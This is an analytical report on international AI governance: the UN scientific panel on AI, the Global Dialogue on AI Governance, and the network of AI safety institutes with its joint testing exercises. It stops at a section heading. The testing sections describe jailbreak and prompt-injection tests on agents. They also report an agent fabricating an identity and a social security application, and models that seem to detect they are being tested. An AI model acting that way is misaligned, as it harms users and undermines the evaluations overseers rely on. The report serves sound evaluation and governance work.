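| AI science, advances and trajectories | The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
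| Applications in science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that diabetes causes |
| Economic implications | Young American workers in occupations exposed to AI saw employment fall by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect |
| Security, systems and environment | No common standard exists for measuring AI's environmental effects over its full life cycle |
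| Human rights, information and democracy | Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries within a year |
| Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Developers train and optimize models for only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages |
| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but people rarely measure whether they work |

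One of the panel's main conclusions is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to test or govern it. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mostly see only the results that companies choose to share. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. The panel's members contrast this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies check for safety, and conclude that with AI the public depends largely on "developer goodwill".

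The members also conclude that AI development is concentrated in a few countries and in private companies. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. Companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The members argue that giving poorer countries access to these models would not close the gap, because those countries would still have little influence over how the models work. They cite a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

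The members also found that AI's benefits depend heavily on the conditions in which it is used. The eye screening in India worked because patients could get follow-up treatment. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An average score on an English-language test would not reveal such an error. A panel with members from Ethiopia, Uganda and Burkina Faso is well placed to notice this kind of evidence.

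The preliminary report is 58 pages long, including references. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to a UN transcript. The haste shows in places, such as where the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "unanimous". More seriously, they describe no outside review, whereas the International AI Safety Report had outside reviewers. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the Panel might set up a way to consult outside experts in future. Until it does, the findings rest on the judgement of 40 members, who cannot know every field the report covers.

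The members say they do not know whether AI's help with particular tasks will make whole economies more productive, or how it will affect overall employment. They also see too little evidence to judge how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, or whether existing governance instruments work.

Some of this may have to wait for the first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, that report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Before then, the members plan to publish thematic briefs, which may cover subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. None appears to have been published by early October 2026.

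### Findings without recommendations

The Assembly did not allow the Panel to make policy recommendations. Reporters at the launch were clearly frustrated by this, and one asked why the Panel had not called for an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio replied that this was not its role, and that policy recommendations would make its work "very politicized". His institute, Mila, likewise presents the restraint as a choice that protects the Panel's evidence.

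An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had also concentrated on describing the science thirty years ago, that this had not worked, and that many of its experts had since begun to tell governments what to do. Bengio answered that the UN had given the political task to the Global Dialogue, and that he, Ressa and many of their colleagues also argue about policy in their own names. This division of labour is reasonable, but it makes the Panel's usefulness depend on the Dialogue, which has no power to bind anyone.

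Describing evidence is also harder to separate from prescribing policy than the co-chairs suggested. The members write that rules aimed only at what AI systems produce will "consistently fall behind" systems built to generate and spread persuasive content. Ressa told reporters that this was the strongest directional claim in the document, and that governments should regulate those systems instead of policing individual posts. The members could fairly reply that they were reporting research on which rules work, but a minister would still take the claim as advice.

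### What line-by-line approval would change

Governments play a different role in the IPCC. Scientists write a long assessment and a short Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates then meet to review the summary line by line, and a sentence is normally approved only if no delegation maintains an objection. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the long assessment. Governments accept the long assessment as a whole, without editing each line.

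The General Assembly appoints the UN Panel's members and can question its co-chairs, but it does not vote on the Panel's text, and the members had full discretion over what went in. Bengio defended this arrangement at the launch, arguing that facts and preferences are different and that mixing them compromises the truth. He cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as an example, and said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart.

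Governments did not have to approve the Panel's summary line by line, as they do at the IPCC. This saved time, since a negotiation among 193 governments would hardly have fit into a three-month schedule. It also avoided the risk of a veto by the United States, which had voted against appointing the authors and could have contested every line.

The Panel gave up governments' commitment to its findings. A government that has approved an IPCC summary cannot easily dispute it in the next round of climate negotiations. Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch of the Panel's preliminary report, "We can no longer say we did not know," but governments can still say that they never agreed to the findings. The 117 governments that voted in February endorsed the Panel's members, five months before the Panel published anything.

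For a first report, going without government approval seems clearly better. That might change if governments negotiated binding rules on AI, since each could then pick the findings that suited it. Ho and colleagues left government approval as an option for their proposed Commission on Frontier AI.

### Did politics weaken the science?

Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build a scientific consensus. The UN Panel is a fair test of whether one can, although it has produced only one report.

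Members from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel all put their names to the same text despite their countries' political differences. Ressa told the Assembly that differences between nations had not been the hard part, and that the members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across them on most issues. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai was also impressed by how much the experts had agreed on in so short a time. Ressa, however, was describing her own project. The members' nationalities may also exaggerate how far apart their views were to begin with, since AI researchers from many countries train and work in the same few universities and companies.

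A text that everyone accepts may also be weak. Ressa said that forty people who must agree "build toward the center", so readers were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This caution shows in how some passages handle names. A passage on elections describes cloned recordings of "a sitting Head of State" that urged people not to vote, but does not identify the leader or the country. It also discusses an annulled presidential election but names Romania only in a footnote. A passage on mass surveillance refers to "governments and businesses" without naming any.

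The members were much blunter about the technology. They wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They also named the United States and China as holding most of the computing power. The need for agreement seems to have softened what they wrote about the conduct of particular states more than what they wrote about AI itself. This is tolerable for a scientific body, though it would matter more in a brief on surveillance or disinformation.

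None of this refutes Ho and colleagues, who were mainly concerned that states would use the experts to pursue national interests. The Assembly guarded against that by having members serve in a personal capacity and by giving governments no say over the text. The members have also promised, as UN experts on mission, not to take instructions from any government. The Panel's experience suggests that scientists from many countries can agree when their governments are not involved, but it offers little evidence about what would happen if governments took part.

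The panel's UN host is another possible source of bias, one that Ho and colleagues did not stress. A UN office coordinates the panel's secretariat, and the members start from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum" on risks of this scale. They call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists, and write that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI may help poorer countries. There is no sign that anyone pressed them to say this, and the claims may well be right. But they are claims about institutions, with little evidence behind them, and they will confirm the suspicions of any government that already thinks the UN is overreaching.

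### Closer to the Commission than the Safety Report is

The UN Panel fully fits the scientific consensus-building model. It operates internationally, its task is to set out what researchers know and dispute, and it has published one agreed account. A stricter judge might call it a partial fit until 2027, reasoning that a first report produced in three months without outside review is not yet a proper assessment. But that criticism concerns the report's quality, and the Panel is performing the model's function.

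Of the two scientific bodies, the Panel also more closely resembles the Commission on Frontier AI. Governments founded it, it covers opportunities as well as risks, and its members come from every region. Its scope is broader, however, because it studies subjects such as classroom tools and crop forecasting as well as the advanced AI that Ho and colleagues had in mind. They also wanted the Commission to establish a scientific position on how to manage the risks, whereas the Panel can describe the options but cannot choose among them.

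The UN Panel resembles the IPCC less closely. Both bodies review existing research without prescribing policy, but the IPCC's members are governments, which recruit hundreds of outside scientists to write its assessments. The UN Panel's members are scientists who did the writing themselves.

### Two assessments with Bengio in the lead

The world now has two international scientific assessments of AI, and the same person chairs one and co-chairs the other.

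| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A General Assembly resolution, which the Assembly may review from September 2027 | A British commission that followed the Bletchley Park summit |
| People | 40 members from 37 countries | More than 30 writers, with advisers from 29 countries and three organizations |
| Final say on the text | The members, by broad consensus | Bengio |
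| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
| Time from decision to first publication | 21 months | 6 months, for the interim version |
| Length of the latest edition | 58 pages | 220 pages |
| Position of the United States | Voted against the appointments | Declined to back the 2026 edition |

UN procedure mostly explains the difference in speed. Governments took eleven months to agree on the Panel's rules, and choosing the members took more than five months after that. Once appointed, the members published in under five months, slightly faster than the team that wrote the interim Safety Report. Now that the Panel exists, it should therefore be able to keep a yearly schedule.

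There is a good case that the two bodies duplicate each other. Both use the phrase "evidence dilemma" to describe the problem governments face. Both warn that models can recognize tests and that developers hold information outsiders need. The United States supports neither, so the second body has not filled the most obvious gap in the first. Officials in a small ministry may not have time to read even one of the two documents.

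The UN has unhelpfully presented the Panel's work as if there had been no earlier assessments. Its press release called the preliminary report the "first global, independent scientific assessment of AI opportunities, risks and impacts". This is defensible only because of the word "opportunities". The British government's web page for the interim Safety Report of 2024, the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, had already described that report as independent and international. The Panel's members were more careful, calling the existing assessments valuable but limited by geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity.

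The Panel and the Safety Report arguably complement each other, partly because they emphasize different subjects. The Panel's 58-page report covers much of what the Safety Report left to other bodies, including languages, schools, farming and the environment, but it is too short to examine biological or cyber risks in similar depth. The two also have different backers, so if Britain stopped funding the Safety Report, or the General Assembly let the Panel lapse, governments would still have one international assessment.

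On balance, the second view seems stronger, provided that each body keeps to what it does best. The Panel could rely on the Safety Report for frontier risks and focus on questions few others are studying. Its planned briefs on child safety and the environment would fit that division. But governments should be careful about treating agreement between the Panel and the Report as independent confirmation, because both draw on much of the same research and Bengio leads both.

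## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its link to the Panel

The UN Panel leaves policy to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every UN member state and to companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

### A forum that cannot take decisions

The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue in August 2025, in the same resolution that set up the Panel. It defined the Dialogue as a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing good practice, so that AI serves the UN's development goals and narrows digital divides. The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion, including safe systems, human rights and open-source software. Neither the Dialogue nor the Panel may address military AI.

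The resolution gives the Dialogue no power to adopt decisions, declarations or recommendations. Its only regular written product is a summary drafted by its two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the second session must also consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. These understandings would be soft law at most. The resolution sets no voting rule. If the co-chairs seek consensus, as is usual in UN consultations, one determined government could weaken the text.

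The President of the General Assembly appoints new co-chairs for each session, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia led the first. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the October 2026 appointment of Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, who have less than seven months to prepare the second session.

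The Dialogue has no staff of its own. Four UN bodies share the secretariat, according to a United Nations (2026) briefing note: the Secretary-General's executive office, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the work for Geneva, and the digital office takes over for New York. Funding comes from existing UN budgets and voluntary donations, which can also pay for delegates from developing countries to travel.

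It is uncertain whether the Dialogue will continue after 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a July discussion among AI policy experts, some of whom thought the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session. The resolution provides for annual meetings with no end date, but it names venues only for 2026 and 2027, and the Assembly may reconsider the arrangement from September 2027.

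### Two days in Geneva

Six months of consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

Accounts of the attendance differ. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the co-chairs' count of more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 60 ministers. The larger figures probably include people who registered but did not come. Guterres told the hall that 193 nations were taking part, but by the co-chairs' count about thirty member states sent no delegation. Even so, 163 is a high number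 for a field in which most countries have had no part in the major discussions.

The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the Panel an hour to present its report. Bengio and his co-chair Maria Ressa spoke first, followed by a representative of each of the seven working groups. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Setting the Scene*, records no questions from governments. The presentation ended with the words "Please act", and governments then gave prepared statements.

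Each country had three minutes to speak, and leaders and groups of countries had five. The organizers set the microphones to switch off when the time ran out. Uruguay's representative, who spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, seems to have been cut off partway through her last proposal. Several speakers welcomed the Panel's report, but others mainly described their own programmes. Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister, for example, reported that 92% of his country's public services were online. The format let many countries speak but left governments little time to question the evidence or each other.

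The rest of the programme included discussions in four thematic clusters. The examples in the table come from ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*.

| Cluster | Subjects | Example of what speakers said |
|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects | People want better jobs, health and education, not better AI (Lacina Koné, head of the Smart Africa alliance) |
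| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps, access, open-source software and open models | The lack of capacity to oversee AI is one of the least-discussed divides (Urvashi Aneja, Digital Futures Lab, India) |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems and compatible national rules | Good governance connects different approaches and does not make them uniform (Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister) |
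| Human rights | Rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights principles should become concrete obligations and red lines (panellists) |

### What governments said

The United States took part in the Dialogue, although it had earlier called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. Tanner and colleagues describe the American participation as "working level". They report that the US speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, stressed adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, answered the charge of overreach without naming any country. She said the UN Charter already commits members to solving economic, social and humanitarian problems together.

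Roberto Viola, who runs the European Commission's digital department, spoke for the EU. He wanted discussions to be based on a credible and independent scientific baseline, and he warned of a race to the bottom in which developers pursue technological advances regardless of the consequences. Luxembourg's Prime Minister, Luc Frieden, went further and said that countries must be prepared to set binding international rules where voluntary principles are not enough.

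The Group of 77 and China treated AI as "first and foremost a development issue". It asked for permanent support for capacity-building, new voluntary financing, a Dialogue that leads to practical action, and better coordination across the UN. Zambia spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which also wanted countries to share risk assessment tools and safety-testing data. The Group of Friends urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that violate international law. This would suit China, since the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to it.

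China joined the bloc's statement and also received some praise during the Panel's presentation. Song Haitao, one of the Panel's two Chinese members, told delegates that China had empowered developing countries through its cooperation with the UN, according to the English interpretation. Song serves on the Panel in a personal capacity, so praising his own government was out of place.

Speakers were more divided on human rights than the general tone of the meeting suggested. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares the written statements. Those of the Group of 77 and China, the Group of Friends, Türkiye and Japan do not mention human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to international human rights law. The split is not simply between rich and poor countries. Uruguay also delivered the statement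 of the Group of 77 and China, so the omission of human rights from that statement may reflect what a very large group could agree on rather than what each member wants.

### A summary that no government had to approve

Guterres made several proposals at the opening session. The most detailed was an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for companies: test systems for child safety under independent oversight before children can use them, prevent and report sexual images of children, and connect children in distress with human support. He also said he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that the UN launched an AI Resource Hub on the second day. Neither the proposals nor the hub required the attending governments to agree to anything.

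The Dialogue's own product was the co-chairs' summary, an 18-page document published on 8 September. López and Tammsaar listed four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them will take sustained investment and cooperation.
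- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

Governments would probably object to little of this, and none had to approve it. Some press coverage made the outcome sound firmer than it was. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that the Dialogue itself had called for such a system, although the Dialogue cannot adopt a position.

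Some observers had hoped for more. In January 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed a roadmap with annexes that governments would negotiate and implement. It described the Dialogue's mandate as turning scattered initiatives into a coherent architecture, which goes well beyond the resolution. Tammsaar also wanted Geneva to spark AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that adopted the UN Charter. But he gave delegates a more realistic objective for the two days, which was to understand differences better, not to eliminate them.

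The Dialogue partly fits the model of political consensus-building and norm-setting. It brings governments together and has identified some common ground, but they have not agreed on a response or set a norm. UNESCO's member states, by contrast, negotiated and adopted the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.

The Dialogue does not fully fit the model because its mandate is narrower. One could still argue for a full fit, since it operates internationally, has produced an output and does exactly what its mandate asks. The grade could rise in 2027 if governments agree on common understandings substantive enough to guide their actions.

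### How far the climate comparison goes

Climate policy is the obvious precedent for pairing a panel of experts with a political forum. The IPCC assesses the science, and governments negotiate at the yearly UN climate conferences. Governments can also use the conferences to put questions to the scientists. At the Paris conference in 2015, they invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming, and it published the report in 2018.

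At the next conference, in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed wording that would have "welcomed" that report, presumably because they expected others to use the agreed wording against them later. No government had a similar reason to fight over the UN Panel's report in Geneva, because there was no agreed text.

The main difference between the Dialogue and the climate conferences is that no AI treaty underlies the Dialogue. The climate conferences bring together the parties to the 1992 UN climate convention. The parties have obligations under it, such as reporting their emissions, and they can adopt decisions and negotiate further agreements. A climate conference also gives negotiators about two weeks to work on texts, while the Dialogue lasts two days at most.

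The link between the experts and the forum is also weaker, partly because governments never approved the UN Panel's findings. In addition, the Dialogue cannot commission a study under the resolution, since the Panel chooses the subjects of its own briefs. But the Panel plans to incorporate the Dialogue's results into its later work, according to Fudan University, so governments have at least an informal way to influence what it studies.

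A better comparison may be with climate diplomacy before there was a climate treaty. In 1990 the IPCC's first assessment went to the Second World Climate Conference, which was also in Geneva. Ministers there adopted a declaration that called for negotiations on a convention. The General Assembly set up those negotiations the following month, and governments signed the convention in 1992. The lack of a treaty is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the Dialogue, but its 2026 meeting, unlike the 1990 conference, ended without an agreed declaration.

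### One finding, from the report to the summary

The Panel found that poorer countries need the capacity to shape AI as well as access to it. This finding on the AI divide is a convenient test of the Panel's pairing with the Dialogue, because it appears at every stage.

1. On 1 July, the Panel published the finding in its preliminary report.
2. On 6 July, two working-group speakers made a related point to the Dialogue. Joëlle Barral said that "access alone does not equal benefit", and Loreto Bravo explained that a country may have AI tools but lack the data, skills and institutions to use them well.
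3. Governments took up the idea the same day. The Group of 77 and China said the report confirmed developing countries' concerns, and that the next divide would increasingly be about the capacity to shape technology. Lesotho's deputy prime minister said much the same about small and developing states.
4. Speakers in the cluster on AI divides called for long-term investment so that countries could create, adapt and govern AI instead of only consuming it.
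5. On 8 September, the finding appeared in the first of the co-chairs' four areas of convergence, with the condition that countries build "capacity, not access alone".

The experts' idea therefore reached the forum's written conclusions in about ten weeks. But so far it has not led governments to provide money, start a programme or make a commitment. The second area of convergence calls sustained investment "essential" without saying who should pay. The Global Fund and the Resource Hub would both help with capacity, but Guterres had proposed the fund before the Panel reported, and the UN launched the hub only six days after the report, too soon for the report to have prompted it.

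The Panel also probably did not change anyone's mind. The 2025 resolution already included capacity gaps, and governments had ranked capacity-building first in submissions made before the Panel's report came out. The Panel gave scientific support to something most governments already wanted. That can be useful in a negotiation over money, but it makes this an easy test of the Panel's influence.

Panel members repeated their warnings about controlling and testing advanced systems to the Dialogue, and Guterres asked for common baselines and common methods of evaluating frontier systems. Yet none of the four areas of convergence mentions testing or controlling advanced AI. In its first year, the pairing of the Panel and the Dialogue worked well for a finding that implied rich countries and donors should help, but much less well for one that would place demands on the few companies that build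 frontier systems and the governments that host them.

### A talking shop with a seat for everyone

Critics can fairly call the Dialogue a talking shop. Some experts at the July discussion found the Geneva session abstract and the way forward unclear, given the coming change of leadership at the UN and tensions between major powers. Developing countries also had complaints. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for the Global South, called for implementation with financing and measurable progress. The Group of 77 and China asked for the Dialogue to go beyond exchanging views.

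The UN replies that universal membership is the purpose of the Dialogue. Countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the existing rules, while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. Some experts at the July discussion also saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. A smaller forum would probably reach agreement sooner, but it would exclude most of these governments. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says the inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes substantive agreement harder.

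This is a good argument against leaving the job to the G7 alone, but it is less persuasive to the Group of 77, whose members already have seats and want results from them. A three-minute speech gives a country little influence, especially when the country with the most leading AI companies sends an adviser.

The Dialogue's best prospect for a practical result in 2027 may be access to AI and the capacity to govern it, the subject on which governments are closest. EJIL: Talk! suggests the Dialogue could obtain real commitments there, because the theme recurred in the statements and fits the UN's work on development. The safety of frontier systems looks much less promising. The experts at the July discussion thought American engagement would improve any multilateral forum's chances, so Williams and Cha may have to choose between firm understandings that the United States rejects and vague ones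 it can accept.

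## The international network of AI safety institutes

The co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue listed no common ground on testing advanced AI. Some governments already test it through public bodies known as AI safety institutes. Nine countries and the EU linked theirs in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

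### From Seoul to San Diego

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, as TIME reported. Japan and Singapore soon followed, and the EU set up an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council. In December 2023, the UN Advisory Body said such institutes could be networked.

Ten countries and the EU took up the idea at the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records their "shared ambition" to develop a network. It lists steps the network might take, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents and creating tests together. The statement is soft law at most, and it sets no deadlines and assigns no tasks.

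Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become members. The US government announced in September that Kenya would fill the last place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*.

The Network opened in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. In their *Mission statement* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the members called themselves "technical organisations" and chose four priorities: research, testing, guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They qualified each priority with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member promised to share anything in particular. The meeting also brought more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to Jackson's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (2024).

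The members met again in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego that December, when they confirmed the new name and made Britain the coordinator. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document.

### Ten members, one enforcer

The table gives each member's current institution, where it has a distinct name, and an example of what that member has contributed.

| Member | Example of its contribution |
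|---|---|
| Australia (Australian AI Safety Institute) | Ran some of the cybersecurity tests on AI agents |
| Canada (Canadian AI Safety Institute) | Wrote about what evaluators should disclose |
| European Union (AI Office) | Ran some of the cybersecurity tests on AI agents |
| France (INESIA) | Tried out different instructions for AI models that grade other models |
| Japan (AI Safety Institute) | Repeated tests in Japanese to check the results |
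| Kenya | Wrote ten new fraud tasks for testing agents |
| Singapore (AI Safety Institute) | Led the testing across languages |
| South Korea (AI Safety Institute) | Studied whether larger models behave more safely |
| United Kingdom (AI Security Institute) | Coordinates the Network |
| United States (Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) | Hosted the San Diego meeting |

Most of these bodies can test models and advise governments but cannot order a company to do anything. Their access to unreleased models usually depends on the developer's consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the two companies agreed in August 2024 to let the American institute test their models before and after release, under memoranda that were not legally binding.

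The EU AI Office differs from the Network's other members because it also enforces law. It supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which requires their evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The Network recommends much the same, but evaluators in Singapore or Kenya don't have to follow its recommendation.

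### Three joint exercises

The members have tested models together three times. The American institute helped lead the pilot, but the final reports on the other two exercises do not list it among the participants. The other nine members took part in both.

| | Pilot | Language exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore for leaks and fraud, Britain for cybersecurity |
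| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One open and one closed model for leaks and fraud, two open models for cybersecurity |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | About 700 prompts on five kinds of harm | 156 tasks on leaks and fraud, two sets of hacking challenges |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |

The pilot tested whether three governments would get the same result from the same model. The testers knew that two of their three benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but this did not matter for their purpose. On a set of primary-school maths problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the three teams then compared their code and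 traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's answers and to how their software picked out the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The model scored 82.7 in the American version of a reading test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one, and debugging could not remove the differences. They arose largely because the American testers had spent more time writing instructions to help the model do well. None of these scores is wrong, since a tester may reasonably want to measure either a model's best performance or how it responds to a plain request. But if a regulator had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only the American test.

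The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages, and the model did best in English. This result led to the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The participants translated or checked more than 6,000 prompts, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Native speakers and a third AI model then judged the answers.

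The safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, including in widely used languages such as Japanese and Mandarin. The share of acceptable answers stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Jailbreaks succeeded most often. In Malay, Cantonese and several other languages, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. Vij and colleagues treat these results as indicative only, because they ran most tests once and had few people to check each language.

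The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. In the strand on leaks and fraud, the testers gave two agents simulated tools such as email and banking software. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. The rest were requests that an agent could easily handle carelessly, such as posting a batch of messages when one contained a password.

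*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures are far below the best results in the language exercise, which had reached about 99%, but they are not a clean measure of danger because an agent could fail a harmless task by using a tool wrongly. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. More competent agents should make fewer such errors, but they will also complete more of any criminal task they accept.

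The results cast more doubt on automated grading. Two AI models also graded the agents, and according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, they disagreed with the human graders in 23% and 28% of cases on average. The models were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the AI graders classified the request as harmless.

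Some agents also seemed to detect that the situation was artificial. One created a fake identity and an application for a social security number, then advised the user to "use such simulations responsibly". An agent that misbehaves because it treats the situation as simulated might behave better in real use, or it might make the same assumption there.

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office varied the test settings to see which ones changed the scores. Doubling how much text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. But the agents ran into bugs in the testing software on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated their abilities. A government relying on such a test could therefore wrongly call a model harmless.

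The members learned from the exercises how easily a test can mislead. The exercises did not establish whether any model was safe, and the members had not intended them to. The Network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise by early October 2026, although South Korea and Singapore ran one together on data leaks, described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

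### The 2026 guidance on evaluation

The Network drew on its experience to write *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), which offers advice to third-party evaluators, meaning organizations that test models they did not build. It covers tests in which software grades the answers, often with the help of another AI model.

The members had already announced eight areas of consensus in February 2026, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most were general principles, such as having a clear objective and reporting methods openly. The July document is more practical. Its main recommendations include the following:

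- Evaluators should decide what they want to measure before choosing a test, and should check that the test is neither too easy nor likely to have been in the model's training data.
- They should divide the questions into separate sets. A few questions are for exploring, typically 70 to 80% for adjusting the instructions and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. Someone who adjusts the instructions on the same questions that produce the score will get a flattering result.
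- They should grade all models in the same way, but may give each model different instructions if the aim is to find its best performance.
- They should compare a sample of automated grades with human ones.
- They should keep full records, including the model version, the provider and whether safeguards were on.

Several of these points address problems from the exercises. For example, evaluators are advised to choose instructions that suit their purpose and to report what they did, which is a sensible answer to the dispute over the reading test. This explains why two scores differ, though it does not give a regulator a single correct score.

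The document leaves out much of what governments most want to know. It does not cover agents in depth, and it omits attempts to break safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, and whether a model would help someone make a weapon. NAAIMES also excludes the interpretation of results, although in 2024 the Network gave shared approaches to interpreting tests as its example of guidance. Two institutes could therefore follow every recommendation, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release.

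The members also list questions they have not settled, including whether a cheaper, less thorough version of a test counts as good practice, what an evaluator with little money should do first, and how to measure how often a model recognizes that it is being tested but does not mention it. In February they disagreed about how flexible report templates should be, and left open whether every evaluation needs a theory of how what it measures could cause harm.

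Some members have since given their own answers. Canada's institute argues in ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should disclose enough for others to understand and trust a result, but withhold details such as datasets on chemical or biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute advises testers with few resources to start with the decision the test will inform. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends testing whole applications, since these are what people use. Each of these recommendations is one institute's view, not an agreed position. The Network plans to work on agents next.

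### Why it is only partly a regulatory network

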